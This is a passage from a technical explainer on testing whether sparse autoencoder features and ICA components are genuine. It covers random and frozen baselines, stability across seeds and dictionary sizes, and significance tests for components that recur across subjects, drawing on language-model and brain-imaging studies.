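Nobody knows the correct directions for a real language model, so Korznikov and colleagues compared trained SAEs with versions whose training was restricted. In the frozen-decoder version, the directions keep their random starting values while the encoder learns. In the frozen-encoder version, the encoder vectors, which determine when each feature responds, stay random, and only the activation thresholds and the decoder learn. In the soft-frozen version, each direction can move during training, but its cosine similarity to its starting direction must stay at 0.8 or above. They trained all of these on activations from two layers of Gemma-2-2B and one layer of Llama-3-8B, using 500 million tokens of text.

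Besides explained variance, the results were scored on interpretability, probing and causal editing. For interpretability, one language model writes a description of a feature from the texts that activate it most. A second model uses the description to predict which of 100 other passages activate the feature. Half of them do, so random guessing scores 0.5 on average. For probing, the analyst picks the feature whose activity best separates two classes of text, such as positive and negative reviews, and measures how accurately a classifier using only that feature can tell them apart. For causal editing, the experimenter transfers feature strengths from one word to another. A successful edit might make the model place Paris in Japan while still stating that Parisians speak French. The score averages success at changing the intended fact and success at leaving other facts unchanged.

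These results are for BatchTopK on layer 12 of Gemma, averaged over three seeds. Both frozen versions use the same type of random starting values as the team's main experiments.

| Version | Explained variance | Probing, one feature | Probing, five features | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.849 | 0.720 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.723 | 0.728 |
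| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.797 | 0.554 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.731 | 0.641 |

In the paper's headline comparison, the best baseline for each score reached 0.87 against 0.90 for interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 for probing, and 0.73 against 0.72 for causal editing. No single baseline did this well on all three. The frozen decoder came closest on probing but did poorly on editing, and only about 30% of the frozen encoder's features scored above 0.7 for interpretability.

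Some of the gaps are also small enough to be noise. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, scored the same Gemma SAE five times with different evaluation seeds. He estimated that an analyst should rely on a difference between two single runs only if it exceeds about 0.035 for one-feature probing or 0.016 for interpretability. By that standard, the probing gap of 0.03 could be noise, but the interpretability gap of the same size probably isn't. Across all layers and both main designs, Korznikov and colleagues found that full training was significantly better in 30 of 30 comparisons for explained variance, 21 of 30 for one-feature probing and 20 of 30 for causal editing. They used only three seeds per version, so a non-significant difference is only weak evidence that two versions are equally good.

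The causal editing score has a high floor because an edit that does nothing earns about half of the available score. Such an edit fails to change the intended fact but leaves all the others alone. On Llama, one frozen-decoder SAE failed completely, explaining none of the variance and scoring exactly 0.5 on probing, yet it scored 0.485 on causal editing. The fully trained version scored 0.527, so we can learn little about either dictionary from their similar scores on that layer. On layer 12 of Gemma, the soft-frozen version's 0.728 is well above the floor, while the frozen decoder's 0.554 is close to it.

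The soft-frozen version is also less random than its name suggests, because training can still move its directions toward a target. A direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting value consists of 0.8 times that value plus 0.6 times a perpendicular direction, which training can choose freely. Its cosine with a target can therefore reach about 0.6, nearly 30 times the typical chance value. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that this version can't learn meaningful directions, because they calculate a probability below 10⁻³¹⁵ that any of 73,728 random starting directions has a cosine of 0.8 with a given target. That calculation covers only the starting directions, not where training can move them. When the team tightened the limit from 0.8 to 0.95, which still allows a cosine of about 0.31 with a target, the probing score fell only from 0.659 to 0.637 and the editing score from 0.728 to 0.681.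 These results show that imprecise directions can still score well, but they don't show that random directions do just as well.

The frozen decoder's directions are truly random, but the encoder can still learn when each feature should be active. The probing result suggests that much of the score depends on the encoder, or on the large number of features to choose from, and less on the decoder's directions.

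### Language models with random weights

Another baseline is an SAE trained normally on a language model with randomised weights. In a well-known precedent from neuroscience, researchers in 2009 put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found brain regions that appeared to respond, because it didn't correct for the number of locations tested. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives a similar demonstration using BERT, an older language model, with random weights. A simple classifier could still predict from its activations, to some extent, whether a film review was positive. According to the paper, correcting for multiple tests removes the easy false positives, but some effects that are well above chance are still no larger than in a random network.

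Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, applied this control to SAEs. They used the Pythia family of language models, with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and trained SAEs on the original models and on four altered versions:

- One version had new random weights throughout, with the same mean and variance as each original weight matrix.
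- Another had random weights but kept the trained token embeddings, the vectors that represent each token at the input.
- A third had the weights from before training began.
- The last had trained weights, but received a fresh random vector in place of the embedding each time a token occurred.

For each SAE, a language model described 100 features and then used the descriptions to judge which tokens activated them. In Pythia-6.9B, the scores for the trained model and the three versions with random weights overlapped. With random inputs, the scores were close to chance. In the smaller models, random weights did lower the scores, which agrees with Bricken and colleagues' earlier result on one-layer transformers.

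One likely reason is that a model with random weights still receives the same embedding each time a given word occurs. Heap and colleagues found easily described features in these models that responded to single words such as "trainers" or "papers". They also show that if an input is a sparse sum of directions, x = Dz, then multiplying it by a random matrix W gives Wx = (WD)z, which changes the directions but not the sparse code z. An SAE can therefore recover structure that was already in the text or the embeddings.

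A "trainers" feature in a random model could still satisfy both the data claim and the source claim, since it may return in every run and track the word perfectly. The control shows only that the feature can exist without the model learning anything.

### Differences that remain

Korznikov and colleagues describe their work as a criticism of evaluation methods, and Heap and colleagues say that SAEs may capture more from trained models than from random ones. Neither team concludes that SAE features are false. If good and worthless features would both score 0.9, that score is no reason to accept or reject a feature.

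Other measurements do separate trained models from random ones. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each feature's activity was spread over different tokens. The spread increased with depth in trained models but stayed low in random ones. Only the trained models had features that were active on many different tokens and also matched their descriptions well.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained SAEs with many seeds on GPT-2 and on a copy with random weights. Many of the features from the trained model appeared in nearly every run, but few of those from the random model did. Interpretability scores for the random model could still be high, so stability across seeds showed a difference between the models that those scores did not.

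*Sparse Autoencoders Are a Shared Coordinate System for Symbolic Matching* (2026) used SAE codes to match equivalent items in areas such as formal mathematics and cross-lingual vocabulary. The baseline was a random encoder with the same number of features (131,072) and the same sparsity, and both methods gave more weight to rare features. The trained SAE was significantly better in 16 of 17 comparisons. The random encoder did worse than the original activations on every task, so sparsity and the weighting of rare features cannot explain the SAE's advantage. This is stronger evidence for the dictionary as a whole than a high score alone, but it doesn't validate individual features.

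*The Signs Were Always There* (2026) reports a search for interpretable features in the raw dimensions of models, without an SAE. The same search in randomly initialised copies of three models found only one feature in 600 attempts, and that one made no sense. The difference between trained and random models therefore isn't specific to SAEs.

Whether trained SAEs outperform random controls depends on the score. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) compared trained SAEs, an untrained SAE and random activations on labelled images, using the vision model CLIP. An existing score, CKNNA, was higher for the untrained SAE than for the trained ones. Only the paper's own matching scores and one other, TAPAScore, clearly separated the trained SAEs from both controls. Chanin found a similar problem in two language model benchmarks that measure the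 effect of removing features. At one common setting, both scores fell as SAE training progressed, so an analyst relying on them would prefer a barely trained SAE.

### Which baseline to run

The right baseline depends on the claim, because each one removes a different explanation for a good score.

| Claim | Baseline |
|---|---|
| Two directions match | Random directions with the data's covariance, the same number of candidates and the same matching rule |
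| A component is more than noise | The whole algorithm, run on surrogate data |
| Training the dictionary produced the result | Frozen-encoder and frozen-decoder SAEs, and a fully random dictionary of the same width and sparsity |
| The language model learned the property | An SAE trained on a copy of the model with random weights |
| A feature tracks a particular concept | Shuffled concept labels, with a new search for the best feature after each shuffle |
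| The model uses a feature | Random features, matched for properties such as layer and number, in the same intervention |

The repeated search in the fifth row matters because the more features a dictionary has, the more likely it is that one will score well by chance. Suppose 200 passages have random labels, half of them positive. One unrelated feature will classify them with an accuracy of 0.5, give or take 0.035. The best of 73,728 independent features would reach about 0.65 on the same passages. Choosing the feature on one set of passages and scoring it on another removes this advantage.

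Baselines should also be evaluated the same way as the real components. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) found that choices such as the text corpus and the model that writes the descriptions dominate the variation in interpretability scores, so a baseline score copied from another paper may differ for reasons unrelated to the features. Korznikov and colleagues recommend training the baselines on the same data with the same settings, using several seeds where possible, and judging each score separately.

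## Stability when the decomposition is repeated

A component can beat a chance baseline and still depend on arbitrary details of one run, such as the algorithm's random starting point or which stretch of data was recorded. A stability test repeats the decomposition and counts how often the component reappears. The best-known version for ICA is Icasso. SAE researchers use a simpler test based on the same idea.

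### How Icasso scores a component

Most ICA algorithms start from a random guess and improve it in small steps until no further step helps. Different guesses can end in different places, so one algorithm can return different components from the same data. Himberg and Hyvärinen, in *Icasso*, made a test out of this weakness:

1. Fix the algorithm's settings and the number of components.
2. Run the algorithm many times, each time with a new random starting point, a resampled dataset, or both. The resampling method is the bootstrap, which draws as many time points as the recording has, with replacement, so that some occur several times and others not at all.
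3. Pool the components from all runs and compute the absolute correlation between every two of them.
4. Group the components by starting with each one alone and repeatedly merging the two most similar clusters, until the chosen number of clusters remains.
5. Score each cluster, and represent it by its most central member.

The score, called I_q, is the mean similarity inside the cluster minus the mean similarity between its members and all other components.

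Suppose that three runs on two whitened recordings each return two perpendicular directions, a and b. The second run's pair lies 10° from the first run's, and the third run's pair lies 20° from it. On whitened data, the correlation between two components equals the cosine of the angle between their directions. The absolute correlations for cluster a are:

| | a₁ | a₂ | a₃ | b₁ | b₂ | b₃ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
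| a₁ | 1 | 0.98 | 0.94 | 0 | 0.17 | 0.34 |
| a₂ | 0.98 | 1 | 0.98 | 0.17 | 0 | 0.17 |
| a₃ | 0.94 | 0.98 | 1 | 0.34 | 0.17 | 0 |

The nine entries on the left average 0.98, and the nine on the right average 0.15, so the cluster scores 0.83. If all three runs had agreed exactly, it would have scored 1.

The inside average includes each component's correlation with itself, which is always 1. These self-correlations make up a third of the average with three runs but 1% with 100 runs, so using few runs inflates the score. A cluster with a single member has an inside average of 1, so the formula would give it a high score even though no other run returned the component. *Comparing the reliability of different ICA algorithms for fMRI analysis* (Wei, Bao and Fan, 2022) therefore also checked whether each cluster held one component per run.

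### Restarting and resampling

Repeating the decomposition on the same data from new starting points measures algorithmic reliability, which is whether the search keeps reaching the same solution. Resampling the data measures statistical reliability, which is whether a somewhat different recording would have given the same answer.

Restarts alone are not enough to test stability. For example, with unlimited data, every rotation of two Gaussian signals fits equally well, but in a finite recording one rotation will look slightly less Gaussian than the rest. Every restart may find that rotation, and the components will then score close to 1. Resampling the recording changes which rotation looks least Gaussian. If the resulting angles were evenly spread, each of the two clusters would cover a quarter turn and score only about 0.35 (a mean similarity of 0.81 within the cluster minus 0.46 between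 clusters).

### The 0.8 threshold

Himberg and Hyvärinen ranked the clusters by score and looked for a bend in the curve, without proposing a cut-off. They left the number of clusters to the user because the automatic criteria they tried gave different results. On one recording, three criteria gave 9, 12 and 21 clusters.

Later researchers often use a threshold of 0.8. *Data-driven analysis of kappa opioid receptor binding in major depressive disorder*, a brain-imaging study, adopts this value because earlier imaging work had used it. *Symmetric data-driven fusion of diffusion tensor MRI* reports that most studies choose a value between 0.8 and 0.9, and keeps only components above 0.9. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Exploring Frequency-Dependent Brain Networks from Ongoing EEG Using Spatial ICA*, wrote that there was no established criterion and used 0.7. None of these studies derives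 its threshold from a false-positive rate.

The choice of threshold can easily change whether a cluster passes. If the pairs in the example above had been 15° apart instead of 10°, the cluster would have scored 0.73, which passes at 0.7 and fails at 0.8. The score also depends on the number of components and on whether the analyst restarted the algorithm, resampled the data, or did both. Surrogate data would give a better-founded threshold.

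One use of the index requires no cut-off. *Determining the optimal number of independent components for reproducible transcriptomic data analysis* describes running ICA on gene-expression data 100 times for each candidate number of components, then averaging I_q over all clusters. The chosen number is roughly where this average stops behaving as it did with fewer components.

The number of runs seems to matter less. Wei and colleagues compared run counts from 10 to 100 for four algorithms and found no significant difference in I_q. They recommend 10 runs for Infomax, the most repeatable of the four, although their data came from only two people.

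### Two seeds on one language model

For SAEs, subtracting the similarity to features outside the cluster barely changes the index, because unrelated directions in 768 dimensions have an average absolute cosine of about 0.03. Researchers simply match the features of two dictionaries and look at the cosines.

Paulo and Belrose trained two SAEs with 32,768 features each on the output of one layer of Pythia-160M. The SAEs saw the same 8 billion tokens in the same order and differed only in their seed. The strict rule described earlier counts a feature as shared only if its encoder and decoder vectors both match the same feature in the other SAE, each with a cosine of at least 0.7. By this rule, the two SAEs shared 42% of their features. For SAEs with 131,072 features on Llama 3 8B, the share was 30%.

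Adding more seeds reduced the share of unmatched features only slowly. With nine SAEs on Pythia, about 35% of the features in a typical dictionary still appeared in none of the other eight. A curve that levels off above zero fitted the decline much better than one that falls to zero, which suggests that some features would remain unmatched after many more runs.

Some unmatched features still had clear descriptions. One was active on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its written description predicted its activity with a score of 0.87. Its assigned partner in the other dictionary had a similarity of only 0.10 and responded to short fragments inside longer words. On average, though, features that recurred in more runs had better descriptions.

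Overlap fell when Paulo and Belrose used larger dictionaries or allowed more active features per input, and it rose with longer training. Every run used the same data, so these results concern algorithmic reliability and don't show how much the dictionary would change with a different sample of text.

### Ninety-six seeds

A comparison of two runs gives each feature a pass or a fail. Gerasimov and colleagues trained enough SAEs to estimate a probability for each feature. They trained 96 TopK SAEs on the residual stream at layer 7 of GPT-2, with 16,384 features and 64 active per input. Each SAE saw a billion tokens in the same order. They then took one SAE as the anchor and counted, for each of its features, how many of the other 95 dictionaries contained a decoder direction with a cosine of at least 0.7:

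reappearance rate = (number of dictionaries with a match) / 95

The mean rate was about 0.75, but few features were near it. Most reappeared in nearly every run, and a smaller group reappeared in almost none. The team called a feature stable if its rate was at least 0.95 and unstable if it was at most 0.05. About 52% of the features were stable and 10% were unstable.

The mean of 0.75 isn't directly comparable with Paulo and Belrose's 42%. Gerasimov and colleagues used dictionaries half the size, studied a different model at a different position, and required only the decoder directions to match. They allowed several features to share a partner, but one-to-one matching produced nearly the same set of matched features.

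Unstable features were more often active on punctuation, capital letters and fragments of words, and stable ones on phrases, grammatical roles and broader topics, though some stable features responded to just one word. The word "substring" occurred in 39% of the automatic descriptions of unstable features and 11% of those of stable ones, while "phrase" occurred in 4% and 32% respectively. GPT-5 classified features as stable or unstable from the description alone with an accuracy of 0.88.

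The team then tested how much each group contributes. They removed N randomly chosen stable features or 4N unstable ones from the SAE's output, and measured both the reconstruction and GPT-2's next-token predictions when it ran on that output. They removed four times as many unstable features because those are active less often. A typical unstable feature was active on 0.18% of tokens and a typical stable one on 0.44%, so four unstable features together were active more often than one stable feature. Removing the unstable features still damaged the reconstruction and the predictions much less.

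Stable features more often reached high activation values, which may explain part of this gap. The test also averages over ordinary text, so a feature active on one token in a thousand could be important on those tokens without affecting the average much.

### Subspaces that return when features don't

Gerasimov and colleagues also found that, within one dictionary, the unstable features as a group were concentrated in fewer dimensions than the stable ones. Their effective rank, a measure of how many dimensions a set of directions occupies, was 59–65% of the available 768, compared with about 80% for stable features. The main dimensions occupied by unstable features in one run also accounted well for those in other runs. A classifier trained to recognise unstable directions in one dictionary worked almost equally well on another.

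The team concludes that many unstable features are different ways of dividing up the same region. The region is large, so this claim needs a baseline. A random subspace with 450 of the 768 dimensions would capture about 59% of the variance of any unrelated set of directions. Stronger evidence is that one run's subspace described other runs' unstable features nearly as well as it described its own. But this could still be because activations vary more in some dimensions than in others and every dictionary follows the high-variance ones.

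To show that the mechanism is possible, the researchers generated data from 100 known directions in 32 dimensions. Eighty were spread over the whole space, and the other 20 lay in a single plane. SAEs trained with different seeds recovered the 80 almost every time, but features corresponding to the 20 in the plane reappeared only about 25% of the time.

Rotation within the plane can't fully explain that low rate. A cosine of 0.7 allows angles of up to about 45°, and among 20 random directions in a plane, at least one will almost always be that close to any given direction. The SAEs must therefore have learned few features inside the plane, or learned features that pointed partly out of it. Gerasimov and colleagues say the experiment doesn't prove that every unstable feature in a language model arises this way.

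### Changing the size of the dictionary

The analyst chooses the number of components, and a component that appears at only one setting depends on that choice. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) compared eight sparse autoencoders (SAEs) trained on GPT-2 Small, with 768 to 98,304 features, by moving features from a larger SAE into a smaller one. If the reconstruction improved, the feature carried information that the smaller SAE lacked. If it got worse, the smaller SAE already covered that information, and the combined SAE counted it twice.

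Cosine similarity predicted fairly well whether a feature would improve the reconstruction. Features whose closest match in the smaller dictionary had a similarity below 0.7 tended to improve it. Of the 1,536 features in the second-smallest dictionary, 657 had no close match among the 768 in the smallest. One of these was active on the phrase "make sure", and its nearest neighbours had cosine similarities of about 0.3. On inputs where it was active, the smaller SAE's error rose by 0.59, twice as much as the larger SAE's.

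Leask and colleagues chose the 0.7 threshold after looking at these data, and chose 0.4 for SAEs on Gemma-2-2B the same way. The share of "new" features therefore depends on a cut-off that doesn't carry over from one model to another.

Other features in the larger dictionaries seemed to combine several smaller ones. Suppose a small dictionary has three features for colours and three for shapes. A blue square then needs two active features. A dictionary with nine features can have one for each combination of colour and shape, so only one has to be active. The preference for sparsity favours this arrangement even if the model represents colour and shape separately.

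To look for such combinations, the team trained a second SAE on the 49,152 decoder directions of a large SAE. It represented the direction of an "Einstein" feature as a sum of directions for science, famous people, Germany and a few other themes, including words that begin with a capital E. A language model given only descriptions of such parts picked the right feature out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% by chance. However, the second SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the directions, so it is too strong to say that "Einstein" is nothing more than the sum of its parts.

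Whether ICA recovers a brain network can also depend on the number of components. Wylie, Kronberg and colleagues (2021), in *Stable Meta-Networks, Noise, and Artifacts in the Human Connectome*, used ICA to split brain scans from 1,084 people into 2 to 300 components. The network for movement and touch was missing with two or three components and appeared complete with four. A control network on the left side of the brain was missing with eight components and returned with nine. Neither absence shows that the network didn't exist.

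The setting can also lower a real network's I_q. When a network is close to splitting in two, some resampled runs may return the whole network and others only part of it. Wylie and colleagues therefore average a component's index with those of its closest matches at neighbouring settings, giving more weight to closer matches. An SAE researcher could do the same across dictionary sizes.

### Changing the amount of data

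Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) need far less data to reconstruct well than to learn repeatable features. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* compares SAEs trained on 5, 25 and 50 million activation vectors with a reference trained on 500 million. The table gives results for Gemma-2-2B. "Same partner" is the percentage of features for which matching by encoder and matching by decoder give the same feature in the reference dictionary. "Strict match" also requires both cosine similarities to be at least 0.7.

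| SAE type | Training vectors | Same partner | Strict match |
|---|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK | 5 million | 66.6% | 2.2% |
| BatchTopK | 25 million | 80.2% | 16.9% |
| BatchTopK | 50 million | 83.5% | 28.9% |
| ReLU | 5 million | 76.2% | 28.4% |
| ReLU | 25 million | 83.1% | 41.1% |
| ReLU | 50 million | 85.3% | 47.3% |

At 25 million vectors, the SAEs preserved the model's predictions almost as well as the reference, but most of their features failed the strict test. An analyst who stops training when reconstruction levels off will therefore stop too early to get repeatable features.

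Shared starting points may explain much of the agreement in the "same partner" figures. Of three matched pairs that the paper prints as examples, two have the same index number in both dictionaries. One is feature 2782, which responded to the word "average" in one dictionary and to mathematical formatting in the other. With thousands of features, these matching numbers would be extremely unlikely unless the runs began from the same random values. If they did, a feature's encoder and decoder could both point to the same partner simply because neither had moved far from where it started.

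More training doesn't remove the instability. Gerasimov and colleagues extended training to 10 billion tokens, and the share of unstable features levelled off at about 8%.

### When the training procedure creates the agreement

Shared starting points also complicate comparisons between public dictionaries. Paulo and Belrose learned from Google DeepMind's interpretability team that every SAE in Gemma Scope, a widely used public collection, started from the same seed. Features may match across its dictionaries partly because of that shared seed.

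A dispute over archetypal SAEs turns on the same issue. Fel and colleagues proposed this design in 2025 as a remedy for instability. An archetypal SAE builds each direction as a weighted average of reference points, which are the centres of clusters in the activations:

D = WC

The rows of C are the cluster centres, and each row of W holds non-negative weights that add up to one. A relaxed version lets each direction move a limited distance from its weighted average of the centres. Fel and colleagues reported that the dictionaries were more similar across runs than those of ordinary SAEs.

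Brzozowski and Chung (2026), in *Ablating Archetypes*, objected that the runs had all started from identical dictionaries. Every run used the same cluster centres and started with W equal to the identity matrix, so D = C before training. To test the design itself, they gave each run random starting weights and tracked the distance between two dictionaries (one minus the cosine to the nearest neighbour). After 50 million tokens, the distance had fallen from about 0.88 to 0.35 for archetypal SAEs. Ordinary TopK SAEs with random starts reached 0.17.

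They also separated the effect of the starting point from that of the constraint. The table shows the distance between two trained dictionaries after one-to-one matching, and the explained variance, for Pythia-160M and the image model DINOv2.

| SAE version | Distance, Pythia | Explained variance, Pythia | Distance, DINOv2 | Explained variance, DINOv2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, random start | 0.200 | 0.937 | 0.433 | 0.573 |
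| Archetypal, shared start | 0.170 | 0.758 | 0.243 | 0.542 |
| Ordinary, shared start | 0.112 | 0.914 | 0.068 | 0.570 |

An ordinary SAE with the shared start was more repeatable than the archetypal SAE, so the archetypal constraint wasn't needed for the agreement between runs. This is strong evidence about the original comparison but weaker evidence that archetypal constraints never help, since Brzozowski and Chung tried only one group of settings on one layer of a language model and one class of images.

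They also found that the cosine makes unrelated cluster centres look similar when activations lie far from zero, because all the centres then point in roughly the same direction. On Pythia, the average cosine between centres fell from 0.36 to 0.002 after they subtracted the mean activation. An analyst should therefore subtract the mean before using a cosine to measure stability.

Adding a penalty on large weights can also raise the agreement. In *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, Jedryszek and Crook (2026) did this for TopK SAEs on Pythia-70M, and the share of surviving features that passed the strict test between seeds rose from under 2% to about 35%. But with 40 active features per input, only 1,699 of 16,384 features survived the penalty. The number of repeatable features therefore rose from at most about 330 to roughly 600, a much smaller gain than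 the rise in the share. Jedryszek and Crook suspect that an ordinary SAE with a smaller dictionary would show much of the same benefit, but they did not test one.

The choice of SAE design matters as well. Gerasimov and colleagues compared several on the same layer of GPT-2, including HierarchicalTopK, which trains one dictionary to work at several levels of sparsity:

| SAE type | Active features per input | Explained variance | Stable | Unstable |
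|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with sparsity penalty | 62 | 0.833 | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| HierarchicalTopK | 64 | 0.876 | 71.6% | 2.8% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 0.884 | 62.0% | 3.4% |
| TopK | 64 | 0.892 | 52.2% | 9.8% |

In this comparison, the more stable designs reconstructed the activations less well. The stability ranking may not hold everywhere, since Brzozowski and Chung cite another team that found TopK more consistent than the standard design.

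Some methods train for agreement. Jedryszek and Crook describe one that trains several SAEs side by side and pushes them towards similar features. Agreement among those SAEs isn't evidence that the features are genuine, because the training would have produced some agreement from any data. Gerasimov and colleagues avoided this problem by first measuring how often features reappeared across independent runs. They pooled the features of many SAEs, removed near-duplicates, and started a new SAE from the features that had reappeared most often. After brief further training, the new SAE reconstructed the activations about as well as an ordinary one. The evidence for its features comes from the independent runs, and comparing two such pooled SAEs would add little.

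### Errors that repeat

A component can recur in every run and still be an artefact. Himberg and Hyvärinen tested Icasso on a two-minute recording of the brain's magnetic field, with 15 runs from different starting points. The two most reliable clusters came from eye movements and the third from the heartbeat. The fourth was equally repeatable but unidentified, and the seventh came from a digital watch. Icasso had worked as intended, since all the identified signals were present in the data, but the ranking did not show which components came from the brain.

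A component can also recur because the method has a consistent bias. Some ICA algorithms involve no randomness, so they return identical components every time and have perfect algorithmic reliability. Wei and colleagues compared five of these algorithms, and four whose results vary, on the same brain scans. On one person's data, the median I_q was 0.97 for EVD and 0.98 for Infomax, high enough to pass any threshold in use. But the median correlation between EVD's components and their best matches from Infomax was only 0.52. If the scans have one correct decomposition, at least one of these two algorithms did not find it.

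Feature absorption is a likely case in SAEs, because every seed trains on the same objective.

### Real structure that fails the test

An unstable feature may belong to something repeatable that has no preferred axes, such as a concept that occupies several dimensions. Suppose each run represents the concept with positive and negative directions along a set of perpendicular axes, but rotates those axes at random. In two dimensions, every direction from one run lies within 45° of a direction from another. Their cosine is then at least 0.707, so every feature passes the 0.7 rule regardless of the rotation. In three dimensions, the cosine of the best match can be as low as 1/√3, or 0.58, and in n dimensions 1/√n, so features can look unstable even when every run recovers the same subspace.

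Rare features may fail for a different reason. If a dictionary has room for only some of the rare patterns in the text, each run may learn a different subset. The feature for country names in court citations could be an example. If so, it would have no counterpart in the other run's subspace, and a larger dictionary or more data might recover it.

### What a pass or a failure supports

If a component reappears when the decomposition is run from different starting values and on resampled data, it is a repeatable property of those data under that method. This doesn't show that the component is a genuine source. If all runs used the same starting values, their agreement is only weak evidence even of repeatability. The analyst should report which sources of randomness varied between runs.

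The number of reruns limits how precisely a single feature's stability can be estimated. If a feature reappears in all five of five independent reruns, its true reappearance probability could still be as low as 0.55 at 95% confidence, because 0.55⁵ is about 0.05. To show at the same confidence that the probability is at least 0.95, the feature must reappear in 59 reruns out of 59. Two or three reruns are enough to estimate the average stability of a large dictionary, but not to establish that a particular feature is stable.

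A feature that repeatedly fails to recur should not be reported as a unit uniquely determined by the data. The analyst can still make a claim about the subspace if it recurs across runs, or about a broader feature that is stable in a smaller dictionary. Failure to recur doesn't refute the use claim. Intervention tests address the separate question of whether removing matched features has the same effect across seeds.

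## Recurrence across datasets, subjects and models

A bootstrap sample contains only time points from the original recording, so it also contains that recording's faults. If one electrode was loose during the session, ICA may return a component for the loose contact in every rerun. That component probably won't appear in a second session, after the electrodes have been refitted. If a component recurs in separately collected data, it is therefore less likely to have a cause specific to one session, person or batch of samples. Rerunning ICA on the same recording can't provide this evidence, however many times it is done.

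Matches in separate datasets are also stronger statistical evidence than matches in reruns on one dataset. If a spurious component has a 5% chance of matching a component in a new dataset, its chance of having a match in each of three independent datasets is 0.05³, or 1 in 8,000. The probabilities for reruns don't multiply in this way because every rerun contains the same noise. The calculation also fails if the new datasets aren't independent, for example because they come from the same scanner or the same processing software.

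### A significance test for recurring components

Hyvärinen and Ramkumar (2013), in *Testing Independent Component Patterns by Inter-Subject or Inter-Session Consistency*, developed a test for components that recur across people, or across sessions with one person. Their main application is functional MRI, which tracks blood oxygen across the brain. Each component is a map of activity over the scan's small volumes, or voxels. The test has five steps:

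1. Run ICA separately on each person's data, so that nothing pushes the results towards agreement.
2. Correlate every component from one person with every component from another. If the rows of Sₖ and Sₗ are the two people's maps, centred and scaled to length one, the correlations are the entries of Γₖₗ = SₖSₗᵀ.
3. Estimate how large these correlations would be by chance.
4. Convert each component's best match into a p-value and correct for the number of comparisons.
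5. Build clusters from the significant matches, with at most one component per person.

The null hypothesis for the third step is that either ICA returned a random rotation of the whitened data or the subjects' brains have no activity patterns in common. The random-direction distribution described earlier models both cases for columns of the mixing matrix. It doesn't suit brain maps, because neighbouring voxels are correlated, and two unrelated smooth maps will overlap more than two maps of independent voxels.

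Hyvärinen and Ramkumar therefore keep the shape of that distribution but estimate its dimension from the data:

ñ = 1 / (average of γ²)

where γ runs over all the correlations between different people's components. Under the null hypothesis, γ² then has approximately a Beta(1/2, (ñ − 1)/2) distribution. If the average squared correlation is 0.005, for example, the effective dimension ñ is 200. Randomly rotating the components would leave the sum of the squares unchanged, so the analyst can calculate ñ without any simulation. In the team's experiments, a grid of just 25 × 25 points gave an effective dimension similar to that of real scans, which have far more voxels. Genuine matches also raise the average, which lowers ñ and makes the test stricter.

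### The correction for 10 people and 48 components

Ten people form 10 · 9/2 = 45 pairs. With 48 components each, the number of tests is

m = 48 · 45 = 2,160

With 2,160 tests, about 108 matches would pass by chance at an uncorrected level of 0.05. The Bonferroni correction divides that level by the number of tests, so a match can start a cluster only if its p-value is below 0.05/2,160, or about 0.000023.

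That p-value belongs to the best of 48 candidates, so it must be adjusted for choosing the best one. If the correlations are independent, the probability that all 48 stay below some value is the probability for one of them, raised to the 48th power. A single correlation must then have a p-value of about 5 in 10 million. This corresponds to an absolute correlation of about 0.35 with an effective dimension of 200, or about 0.65 with an effective dimension of 48. A fixed threshold such as 0.7 doesn't account for the number of candidates or the effective dimension.

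The rule for adding components from more people to an existing cluster is less strict, because inventing a cluster is a worse error than putting one wrong component into a real one. With r people, a cluster of c genuine components has c(r − c) possible links to the remaining people. If each link is wrongly accepted with probability α, the expected number of false additions per genuine component is at most (r − c)α. This bound is largest for a cluster of two, so Hyvärinen and Ramkumar divide the level by r − 2. For 10 people and a level of 0.05, the result is 0.05/8 = 0.00625.

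The analyst also has to choose a linkage rule. Single linkage adds a component if it matches any member of the cluster, so the last member may not resemble the first two. Complete linkage requires a significant match with every member, which gives smaller and more uniform clusters.

### Results on ten brains

Hyvärinen and Ramkumar applied the test to ten-minute scans of 10 healthy people at rest:

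| Components per person | Level | Linkage | Clusters | Mean cluster size | Components clustered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 48 | 0.05 | single | 25 | 6.92 | 36.1% |
| 48 | 0.05 | complete | 36 | 4.14 | 31.0% |
| 48 | 0.01 | complete | 34 | 3.88 | 27.5% |
| 75 | 0.05 | complete | 93 | 3.92 | 48.7% |
| 25 | 0.05 | complete | 18 | 4.22 | 30.4% |

The clusters included familiar networks, such as those for movement and hearing, each with components from five or six people. But a cluster can be significant with components from only two people, so the test doesn't show that everyone has the network.

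About two thirds of the components had no match at 48 dimensions, but many of these may still be real. The matched share rose to almost half at 75 dimensions, and the team suggests that 48 may have been too few. Networks can also split differently in different people. One cluster contained only part of the default-mode network, a group of regions active at rest, and other parts appeared in separate clusters.

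In simulations where the target chance of finding at least one false cluster was 10%, the actual chance was mostly close to that but reached about 15% when the noise had heavy tails. A borderline cluster from data with many outliers is therefore somewhat suspect.

The more serious limitation is that the test does not distinguish brain activity from artefacts. Artefacts can also recur across subjects, because everyone blinks and has a heartbeat, and everyone in a study may lie in the same scanner. Hyvärinen and Ramkumar warn that artefacts sometimes form consistent clusters, and they know of no evidence that artefacts are systematically less consistent than brain activity.

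### Mutational signatures

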